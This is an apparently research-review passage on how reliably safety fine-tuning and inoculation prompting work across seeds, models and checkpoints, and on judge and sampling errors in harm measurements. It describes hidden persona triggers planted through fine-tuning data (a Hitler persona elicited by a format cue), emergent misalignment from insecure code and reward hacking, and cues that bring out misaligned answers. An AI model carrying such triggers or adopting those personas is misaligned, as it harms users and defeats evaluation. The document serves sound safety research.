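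The largest differences between seeds appear in an experiment on inoculation prompting, in which developers permit or explain bad behaviour in a training prompt that they later leave out. They hope the prompt will account for the bad examples, so that training doesn't make the model's character worse in general.

Separate groups led by Tan and Wichers introduced the method in 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues then reported that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it in training Claude. It therefore matters in practice how reliably the method works from one run to the next.

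Dubiński and colleagues tested it on a dataset that gives a model a hidden persona. The dataset contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, and then it often takes on the persona.

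The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset with ten different seeds, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model 1,000 times to give its name in the unusual format and counted the answers that contained "Hitler". They also asked the same question of models trained without this inoculation prompt.

| System prompt during the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
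|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% in four models and at most 1% in three others |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% in some models, 90% in others |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Close to 100% |

Without a system prompt, inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of the ten models. Dubiński and colleagues left the tenth out of the rest of their analysis, which makes sense for studying the effects of successful inoculation. But the failure matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the method. With only ten models tested, the true failure rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

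The nine models that passed still differed widely. Asked to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. With 1,000 answers per model, sampling noise is only a few percentage points, too little to explain this difference. A developer who trained one model and tested it with this prompt could conclude either that inoculation had worked perfectly or that it had failed almost completely.

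Inoculation did not create all of this behaviour, because the request to be funny also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation. Compared with that 69% average, an inoculated model that stayed at 0% was much better and one that reached 90% was somewhat worse. The inoculation prompt itself never brought out the persona in uninoculated models, so inoculation clearly did create the response to that prompt.

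Differences between seeds may also depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with a system prompt that asked for the answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. This suppressed the persona in every run when the models were tested without a system prompt. The persona returned about 90% of the time with the training prompt. It also returned with some close paraphrases, but not with every similar wording. Dubiński and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from two prompts.

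Whether a model claims to be Hitler is also a narrow measure of harm. On the eight open questions used to measure emergent misalignment, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models' rate was 13%. The persona test shows large differences between seeds partly because it asks a single question with a short answer.

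### Why a seed can change one behaviour and not another

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing the post-training seed left the pattern of refusals almost unchanged, while changing the fine-tuning seed moved the rate at which the persona appeared on a single prompt from 0% to 90%. One likely reason is that the refusal models' training data already showed how to respond to most of the test prompts, so changing the order of the examples made little difference. The models were trained on more than a million examples, including jailbreaks similar to those in the test.

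The persona data constrains what a model learns much less. A model can fit it by taking on the persona only with the exact training prompt, with any mention of roleplaying, or with any short instruction about character. The training data doesn't favor any of these rules, but they lead to different behavior when a prompt asks the model to be funny when roleplaying. Small random differences early in training could then determine which rule a model learns. The more specific prompt about a 20th-century person may have allowed fewer such rules, which would fit its more consistent results, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

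The experiments also measured different things. The 0.984 correlation summarises 3,212 prompts and ignores overall shifts in the rate, while the persona result is the rate on one prompt that the researchers chose because the models disagreed so much on it. If two profiles have the same average and spread, a correlation of 0.984 still allows them to differ by 90 percentage points on up to about 1% of the prompts, or about 32, though Chang and colleagues' results don't show that any such prompts exist.

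## Differences between models and between checkpoints

Repeating a training run with the same recipe can change which prompts a model fails on. Models from different developers also differ in size, data and earlier training, so the same procedure may affect them differently. For example, the extra safety training in 44 languages reduced harmful answers in Amharic for Apertus and Llama but increased them for Olmo.

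Few experiments apply the same safety training to many model families. Most of the evidence comes instead from applying the same harmful or ordinary fine-tuning to several models and measuring how much safety each one loses.

### Twelve open models and GPT-4o

The widest comparison is by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on the insecure code that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families and had between 4 and 671 billion parameters. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. They used two seeds.

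To measure misalignment, they gave each model the beginnings of 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and sampled three endings for each. One sentence began with what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code and threatened the person with a gun after training on insecure code. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every ending from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is then

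gap = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code)

The table shows the five models with a statistically significant positive gap on at least one seed. A positive gap means more misalignment after insecure code. An asterisk marks each significant gap.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
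| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two open models were affected on both seeds and three on only one. Schreiber and Goldstein write that six others were never affected, but their main table lists seven. The seventh is Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no effect on the first seed and has no result for the second. One of the other six, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had a small but significant gap in the opposite direction on the second seed (−0.37).

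The data don't support a sharp division into affected and unaffected models. All five models in the table scored worse after training on insecure code on both seeds, and Llama 3.1 70B narrowly missed significance on the first (p = 0.051, with a cutoff of 0.05). A significant result on only one of two seeds is therefore weak evidence that the seeds really differ. The significance tests also treat the trained models as fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a difference between two separately trained models includes the randomness of training, which resampling the prompts cannot reveal. That randomness may be large here, since DeepSeek-V3.1's two gaps differ by 1.36 points, more than the whole gap in Qwen3-235B.

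Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o. On the eight usual questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. Betley and colleagues had found 20% with the same insecure-code data, so even a successful replication can give a very different rate. GPT-4o's refusal rate on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT again hardly changed, at 98.1% after insecure code and 99.0% after secure code.

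### Size, earlier training and data

Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67, and the only open models affected on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. But OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate. They warn that the correlation could come mostly from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or could reflect differences between model families. GPT-4o's gap is also uncertain, because the correlation uses a gap of 2.38 points, but its scores on the same benchmark, given elsewhere as 90.4% and 77.0%, imply a gap of about 1.3.

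Models of the same size could differ a lot. Averaged over the two seeds, the gap was 3.74 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 in its base version, which had no chat training. In Qwen3-30B, the base version had the larger gap, 0.67 compared with 0.27 for the chat version. If these differences hold with more seeds, a model's earlier chat and safety training can make it either more or less vulnerable to insecure code.

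Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it during training on insecure code. But starting alignment didn't predict the gap between the versions trained on insecure and secure code. The better-aligned models may have had more alignment to lose from any fine-tuning.

A model's resistance also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly more misaligned, including those that insecure code had not harmed. This was a less demanding test of how far misbehaviour spreads, because several of the sentence beginnings concern harm and human safety, which are closely related to bad medical advice. Still, a developer couldn't have used the insecure code results to choose a model that was safe to train on the medical data.

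Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on a version of the insecure-code dataset in which the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after this training, presumably because a well-meaning assistant could give the same answers. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the eight standard evaluation questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven seeds, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Without the note, GPT-4.1's rate was close to zero.

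GPT-4o's resistance to cues depends on the training data. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4.1's rate was only 1.4 times GPT-4o's after training on the mix with 20% insecure code, but about 24 times GPT-4o's after training on the educational data. A developer who had tested only GPT-4o on the educational data would have concluded that insecure code is harmless to train on when it has a stated good purpose.

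Training a model on answers it wrote itself can weaken the cues that inoculation prompting leaves behind, but the effect also varies between models. Dubiński and colleagues found that this training substantially reduced misalignment under such cues in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

### Early stopping

Misalignment may also depend on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints during each run of roughly 40 steps and tested them for misalignment and the ability to write insecure code. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly in misalignment. The table gives the step of that checkpoint and the share of the coding skill the model had learned by then.

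| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93.3% | Step 8, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 96.6% | Step 12, 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No significant gap | Step 28, 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | No significant gap | Step 36, 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B Base | No significant gap | Step 32, 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long and is mostly avoidable.

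The right point to stop training differs between runs. For Qwen3-235B, stopping at step 24 was safe on the first seed, but on the second it meant training for twice as long as was safe. Early stopping therefore requires testing the checkpoints of each new run. The internal measurements that Rao and colleagues tracked during training, such as the size of the weight updates, did not reliably change when a model became misaligned, so they can't replace those tests.

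Early stopping worked less predictably for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, 13 runs became significantly less truthful than their secure counterparts, and stopping early could have prevented this in 11 of them with little loss of skill. The exceptions, one run of Llama 3.1 70B and one of DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, became less truthful before they had learned more than 6% of the coding skill. In the other run of each model, truthfulness did not drop until the model had learned at least 93% of the skill. Whether early stopping works can depend on the seed, even with the same model and data.

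A safe checkpoint may also be safe only under certain prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts that described the assistant as evil or malicious, or that mentioned insecure code. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the model trained on secure code. Stopping early seems to have hidden much of the misalignment in this model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped model behaved more like the secure one. Under the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure model and 74% for the fully trained one.

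For medical advice, early stopping mostly failed. On average, the models became significantly misaligned when the training loss had completed only 39% of its total fall, and none could reach 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. The comparison with code is imperfect because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on code with a skill test and progress on medical advice with the loss. A model can reach the top score on a skill test while its loss is still falling.

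### Learning rate and batch size

If the number of training steps matters, the size of each step should matter too. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size sets how many examples each step uses. Smaller batches give noisier steps. Gradient accumulation combines several batches into one step, which has much the same effect as using a larger batch.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen settings cause much of the safety loss that others attribute to harmless fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on about 14,400 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. With standard settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of harmful requests. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of passes through the data cut this to 4.62%. The model trained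 with the adjusted settings also scored slightly higher on a test of general helpfulness, so its improved safety did not come simply from learning less.

They then compared three model families on plain harmful requests from AdvBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak. They measured all the rates in the table after fine-tuning the models on Dolly.

| Model | Plain requests, standard settings | Plain requests, tuned settings | Disguised requests, standard settings | Disguised requests, tuned settings |
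|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

With standard settings, Qwen did worse than Phi on plain requests, but with tuned settings it did better. A comparison of model families at one setting can therefore reflect how well that setting suits each model. These rates also don't show which family lost the most safety, since that depends on each family's starting rate.

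Tuning also helped more on some prompts than on others. In Llama, it cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of 3.9 on plain requests but only 1.4 on disguised ones. Part of the gain may be general caution, because the tuned Llama model also answered fewer harmless prompts that looked suspicious (74.8% compared with 80.5%).

The training data still matters, since the Llama model gave no unsafe answers when Kim and colleagues trained it on a similar number of examples from ORCA, another ordinary dataset. The 4.62% is also the best result from a search over many settings, so a repeat would probably give a slightly worse one.

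Training settings seem to offer less protection when the training data is itself harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another while having learned the advice at least as well, judged by its training loss. In most of the other combinations of model and data they examined, misalignment also rose as the loss fell.

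A model can learn ordinary instructions without giving up its refusals, so gentler training may preserve both. A model trained on risky advice is learning the harmful answers themselves, so limiting the harm may mean learning less. Insecure code appears to fall between these cases. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which reduced its gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 97.7% of the coding skill. But they measured that skill with a test, so the model may still have fitted the training data less closely.

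### When similar models respond differently

Two models can also behave alike at one checkpoint and then diverge, as the branches of one pretraining run did in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro took copies of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 1B model and finished pretraining one on ordinary web text and another on safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO for helpfulness.

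After supervised fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. The DPO step then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points, but the safety copy's by only 24.0. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks and three seeds. The refusal rates before the DPO step were too close to explain this gap, and a safety test at that point would not have predicted it.

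The gap also appeared outside DPO, when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned to answer about 59% of the problems correctly, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1.

The order of the text mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Refusal on XSTest, one of the three benchmarks, fell by 34.8 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the copy trained on it first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a different pattern with text about how AI systems behave. Among its post-trained models, misalignment was lowest (13.2%) when favourable text of this kind appeared throughout pretraining, and slightly higher (15.2%) when it appeared only at the end. The two results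 concern different texts and different kinds of failure, so neither establishes when safety text works best.

The protection that Lu and colleagues found may not matter much for fully trained models. With the same amount of final text, it shrank from 9.1 points in a model pretrained on 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. The final text clearly changed how much refusal survived, but it may have had little effect on the residual harm rate, since the difference between the copies was weak at most when a classifier scored the answers for harmfulness.

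### Why finished models are hard to compare

Even models built from the same starting point can differ for many reasons at once. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eight publicly available relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than the Instruct model. Most of the drop came from the original base model (17.5 points lower) and one fine-tuned model (14.2 points lower). The other six averaged about 1.3 points lower, though one of them scored 6.2 points higher than the Instruct model. The models' makers had used different data and methods for different purposes, so the scores show which models are less safe but not which part of the training made them less safe.

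Finished commercial models differ even more. A new model may differ from its predecessor in size and pretraining data, and the developer may have changed the system prompt or added filters that block harmful answers. The new model may also have had a much lower harm rate before safety training, so it can be safer even if its safety training reduced that rate by less.

Developers commonly report safety results in a system card, a document published with a new model. These results mostly cover the finished model and sometimes its predecessors, which helps people choose between products. A developer would also need to publish rates on the same prompts from before safety training and from checkpoints during it, ideally for more than one run, to show what the training contributed. Commercial developers rarely release these earlier results, and customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's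 service may not be able to collect them either. Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service returned only the final model, and their attempt to recreate the intermediate checkpoints by training on small portions of the data proved impractical.

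## The case that many apparent subgroups are errors of measurement

Two groups of prompts, or two models, can have different measured harm rates even when their true rates are the same. Someone can therefore accept that safety training leaves some harm behind and still doubt most claims about which prompts or models have more of it.

### Too few answers

Suppose a model has the same 4% chance of giving a harmful answer to every SORRY-Bench request, and a developer draws one answer to each. The benchmark has 44 categories of ten requests. On average, two or three categories will show at least two harmful answers, a rate of 20% or more, while about 29 will show none. There is a 93% chance that at least one category will reach that 20% rate. The developer might well report that the model is weak on certain topics when it is equally safe on all of them.

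Erik Larsen measured how much verdicts vary in *The Instability of Safety* (revised October 2026). He gave 876 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

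These figures overstate the risk of relying on one answer, because a rare label has 20 chances to appear. A label with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20. Many of the changes were also small. On more than half of the requests where the label changed, the answers varied only between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, the label changed on an average of 24.9% of requests, but on only 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal.

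The labels changed on 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word and so should give identical answers. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text under all five seeds for only 18% of requests, compared with 73% for Llama. Small arithmetic differences in the graphics processors probably caused the variation in text.

The judge alone caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and on nine of those requests the judge gave the identical answers different labels. Llama had only one such case among 643 requests. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so a more careful set-up might avoid some of this noise.

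Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. When he kept only those, the share of requests with a changing label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so about two thirds of the instability remained. The drop isn't an exact estimate of judge noise, because both judges can make the same mistake, and removing disputed answers also tends to remove borderline ones.

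Much of the instability may come from copyright requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Unclear rules on what counts as harm probably explain the copyright result better than a failure of safety training does.

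The copyright figure is uncertain. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by searching for keywords, and he doesn't name the model behind the figures. The rates for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total he reports for any model is about 125. Some requests may belong to more than one category.

### Errors by the judge

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistake everywhere can't create a difference between two groups. Let p be a group's true harm rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and f the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. On average,

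measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge flags the same share of harmful answers (s) and the same share of harmless answers (f) in both groups, the measured difference in harm rates is (s − f) times the true difference, so a real gap looks smaller. The judge creates a false gap only if it is less accurate on one group. Suppose two groups both have a true harm rate of 5% and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in the first group and 20% in the second, the measured rates are 6.4% and 23.5%. Formal corrections for judge error exist, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased when a judge's accuracy varies across the test set.

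Chang and colleagues found that the accuracy of their judge, WildGuard, varies with the type of prompt. In an audit of 15 models, it matched human labels on about 84% of answers to prompts from the two sources with jailbreaks, and on 91% to 94% of answers to prompts from the other five. On harmful jailbreak prompts, about 40% of the answers it counted as non-refusals were actually refusals. WildGuard would therefore make jailbreaks look more effective, relative to plain requests, than they are.

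A second judge helps only partly. When WildGuard and another classifier, Qwen3Guard, agreed, they were right 91% to 94% of the time. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time, so a researcher using it alone would have relied on the less accurate verdict for those answers.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much of the uncertainty in a safety score comes from the judge. He used 36 AILuminate prompts, answers from four commercial models and three judges. Differences involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated average score. Of this, 44 percentage points came from some judges being stricter overall, 17 from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12 from judges reacting differently to changes in the grading instructions.

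A judge that is stricter on everything changes the overall harm rate but need not change which topics seem most harmful. Disagreement about particular answers matters more for subgroups, because one judge can then rate a topic dangerous while another rates it safe. The usual standard errors don't account for the choice of judge, and in Messing's safety and political applications they were 53% to 70% too small. More prompts don't remove this source of error, because the same judge grades the new answers too.

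Small judge errors matter most when the measured rate is close to zero. A judge that wrongly marked about one aligned answer in 250 could have produced the whole 0.41% rate that GPT-4o showed with the coding prompt after 10,000 HHH examples. The judge would also have to make fewer mistakes without the coding prompt. This is possible because answers written as Python strings look unusual, but checking it would require human labels.

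### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write a sensible answer, and a judge may mistake the resulting nonsense for harmful content. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions, so models trained on it learn to reply with a single letter. One version of Qwen3 4B trained on ARC also answered harmful requests mostly with single letters, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these answers as unsafe.

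After training on ARC, the measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3 8B. At least some of this increase is false, because a single-letter answer gives no real help with a crime. SafeLoRA, a technique meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning, lowered the 4B model's rate to 4.5%. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that SafeLoRA can also make answers more coherent after this kind of training, which may explain part of the apparent gain in safety.

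Even when a model's answers are coherent, conclusions about its safety can depend on the benchmark or the judge. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B seemed safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful requests from BeaverTails. When Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on general instructions, one judge's scores often showed less harm as training continued, while another's showed more compliance. Both results can be correct, because a response that doesn't refuse a request isn't always harmful.

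Experiments on emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that this avoids counting gibberish and refusals as harm. However, the filter can itself create a difference between prompts. Suppose a model gives ten misaligned answers out of 100, both with a cue and without it. If all the answers without the cue are coherent but only 50 of those with it are, the filtered rate is 10% without the cue and 20% with it. Counting every answer would give 10% in both cases. Neither method is always right, because nobody knows how the model would have answered if it had stayed coherent.

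Measuring misalignment as a share of all answers can hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment that pushed a model's activations increasingly far in a direction linked to misalignment. At the greatest strength, every coherent answer was misaligned, but the model wrote so few coherent answers that the misaligned share of all answers fell. Judged by that share alone, the strongest push would seem to have made the model safer.

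The rate also depends on the thresholds for coherence and alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that these are design choices, so a comparison at one pair of thresholds can mix real differences in behaviour with the effects of those choices. Dubiński and colleagues raised the coherence threshold from the usual 50 to 99 for one version of their coding cue. They also discarded answers that were mainly code and, in the recipe experiment, answers that were recipes. These rules remove answers that repeat the training task, but cued and uncued rates may then come from differently filtered answers.

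Even harmless fine-tuning can produce a few misaligned answers by the usual standard. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data expressing aesthetic or scatological preferences. Those rates come from the eight usual questions and exclude incoherent answers, which made up 24% and 13% of all answers. In small tests, a single answer can also matter. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions and puts the noise floor for an untouched model at about 1.4%, or one answer in 72. It calls a checkpoint dangerous only when more than 6% of the scored answers are misaligned.

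### A default prompt as an accidental cue

A small, unreviewed project from August 2026 shows how filtering and the choice of questions can affect the apparent size of a subgroup. A participant in a short AI safety programme fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 HHH examples. The software automatically added Qwen's default system prompt to every example. That prompt says the model is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud.

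The participant then asked the model 26 questions, 50 times each. It gave misaligned answers 4.99% of the time with the identity sentence in the system prompt and 2.08% of the time without it. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case. HHH training appeared to have made a safe model slightly misaligned and turned its default prompt into a cue for misaligned answers.

Part of the gap came from the coherence filter, which kept 83% of the answers with the identity sentence and 97% of those without it. When all answers were counted, the rates were 3.54% and 1.85%, and the gap shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7. The filter had a larger effect on one question about an expired return, where the filtered rates were 19.2% (five of 26 coherent answers) and 8.9% (four of 45). Out of all 50 answers in each condition, the rates would be 10% and 8%.

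Three of the 26 questions accounted for 47% of the filtered gap. The eight usual questions showed almost no gap on average, and nearly all of the gap came from the other 18, which asked for practical advice. The participant had written those 18 after earlier tests produced misaligned answers on only a few questions, so they are a poor guide to how often the problem would occur elsewhere.

Still, the identity sentence probably has some effect. The gap appeared again with two more training seeds (5.20% against 1.05%, and 5.36% against 1.68%), and removing any one question left a gap of at least 2.4 percentage points. But the repeats used the same questions and the same kind of judge, so they test the effect of randomness in training, not the effect of the choice of questions or the accuracy of the labels.

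### Questions chosen after seeing the results

Measured failure rates can be misleading when researchers choose prompts because those rates were high. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and a researcher draws ten answers to each. The ten worst prompts will have an average measured failure rate of about 28%. New answers to those ten prompts will fail about 10% of the time, because the researcher mostly selected unlucky draws.

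Most research on emergent misalignment uses the same eight questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues chose them after seeing results, to showcase interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Some of the 14-point difference may be real. If the model has a lasting tendency to misbehave when asked about ruling the world or making money fast, new answers to the same questions would show it again, and the eight questions would be a genuine subgroup. Their average would still overstate how often the model misbehaves on questions in general, which the 6% figure estimates better.

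The selection of questions is less of a problem when a comparison uses the same questions on both sides. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight selected questions with and without a coding prompt, so the selection can't by itself explain the gap between the two rates. However, the gap may differ in size on other questions. Choosing the cue after seeing results would be a separate problem, since a researcher who tries enough cues will eventually find one that seems to matter.

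### Findings that survive these checks

Larsen's data are strong evidence that prompts really do differ in how often the model refuses them. By the Llama judge's labels, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time. If every prompt had that same chance of refusal, about 2.5% of prompts would get the same label on all 20 answers, but 68% did. Random noise can't produce that many consistent prompts. However, the prompts may have differed just as much before safety training.

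The finding that models from the same pretraining run tend to fail on the same prompts has held up under the widest range of checks, including human labels and new post-training seeds. Chang and colleagues also used half of each model's answers to pick its worst tenth of prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate on them, so that chance failures in the first half would not inflate the rate.

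Other tests suggest that automated judges are often good enough for large comparisons. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judge models and people gave final answers exactly the same severity score 86.7% of the time, while pairs of people did so 84.3% of the time. The check covered only 80 samples, including reasoning traces, so it could easily miss a weakness on one type of prompt. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed labels at rates based on observed disagreements between judges. The model rankings hardly changed, but random changes can't reveal a judge that consistently misgrades one language or country.

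Some findings about misaligned models were replicated with a new training seed, such as the effect of insecure code on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. When Schreiber and Goldstein's judge graded an answer again, it gave the same score 94% of the time. But it agreed only moderately with a second judge on 100 answers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Filtering also can't easily explain the largest gaps. After training on a mix with 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's coherent answers were misaligned with the coding prompt, compared with less than 0.4% without it. If the misaligned share of all answers had been 0.4% both with and without the prompt, the filter would have had to discard about 98% of the answers with the prompt to produce a rate of 22.3%. Errors by the judge could produce the gap only if it wrongly marked more than a fifth of the coherent answers as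 misaligned with the prompt and almost none without it.

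## How hidden subgroups are found

An outside tester can usually see only a model's answers, while the model's developer also has the training data and the weights. Each extra kind of access makes new searches possible, but any candidate subgroups found still need to be confirmed on fresh samples.

### Sorting a table of failures

A tester who has only the models' answers can build a grid of prompts and training runs, filling each cell with the harm rate over repeated answers. When the prompts and runs are sorted by their average rates, a prompt that all runs handle badly appears as a row of high rates, and a bad run appears as a column of them. If some runs fail only on some prompts, the averages may look normal, but clustering can reveal the pattern by placing runs with similar vulnerability profiles side by side. Profiles are distinctive enough for this, since Chang and colleagues could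 match models to their pretraining runs by profile alone.

Leaving out one prompt or seed at a time shows how concentrated the harm is. The invented grid of 100 prompts and ten seeds has an average harm rate of 2%. If the harm is spread evenly, the average stays at 2% whichever prompt or seed the tester removes. If two prompts cause all of it, removing one of them cuts the average to about 1%. If one seed causes all of it, removing that seed brings the average to zero, and removing any other seed raises it to about 2.2%.

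Removing one prompt at a time can miss a weakness that several prompts share. In the small Qwen 2.5 project on default system prompts, removing any single question left most of the gap, although three questions together accounted for nearly half of it. Removing whole families of prompts, such as all those in one language, is therefore useful too. Neither check can reveal a weakness on prompts that nobody tested.

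### Changing one cue at a time

A table shows which prompts fail but not why. A Korean request written as a mathematics problem could fail because of its language, format or topic. To separate these causes, a tester writes matched prompts, two versions of a request that differ in one feature, and samples many answers to each. Dubiński and colleagues used this method to find the effects of their fish and coding cues.

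The cue may also change what the question invites. Asking how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry might bring smuggling to mind in any model. The tester should therefore give the same pairs to a comparison model that did not have the training in question, and calculate

effect of training on the cue = (rate with cue − rate without cue, trained model) − (rate with cue − rate without cue, comparison model)

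If the cue raises the harm rate from 1% to 9% in the trained model and from 1% to 3% in the original model, the training accounts for six points of the eight-point increase. The method works only for cues that someone has thought to try, and rewriting a prompt often changes more than the intended feature. A translation, for example, may also be longer or clumsier than the original prompt.

### Grouping and naming failures

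Slice discovery methods automatically search for slices, groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Many come from image recognition. *HiBug2* (2025) describes early methods that turned each error into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items, and then clustered the errors. A person or a captioning model then described what the errors in each cluster had in common.

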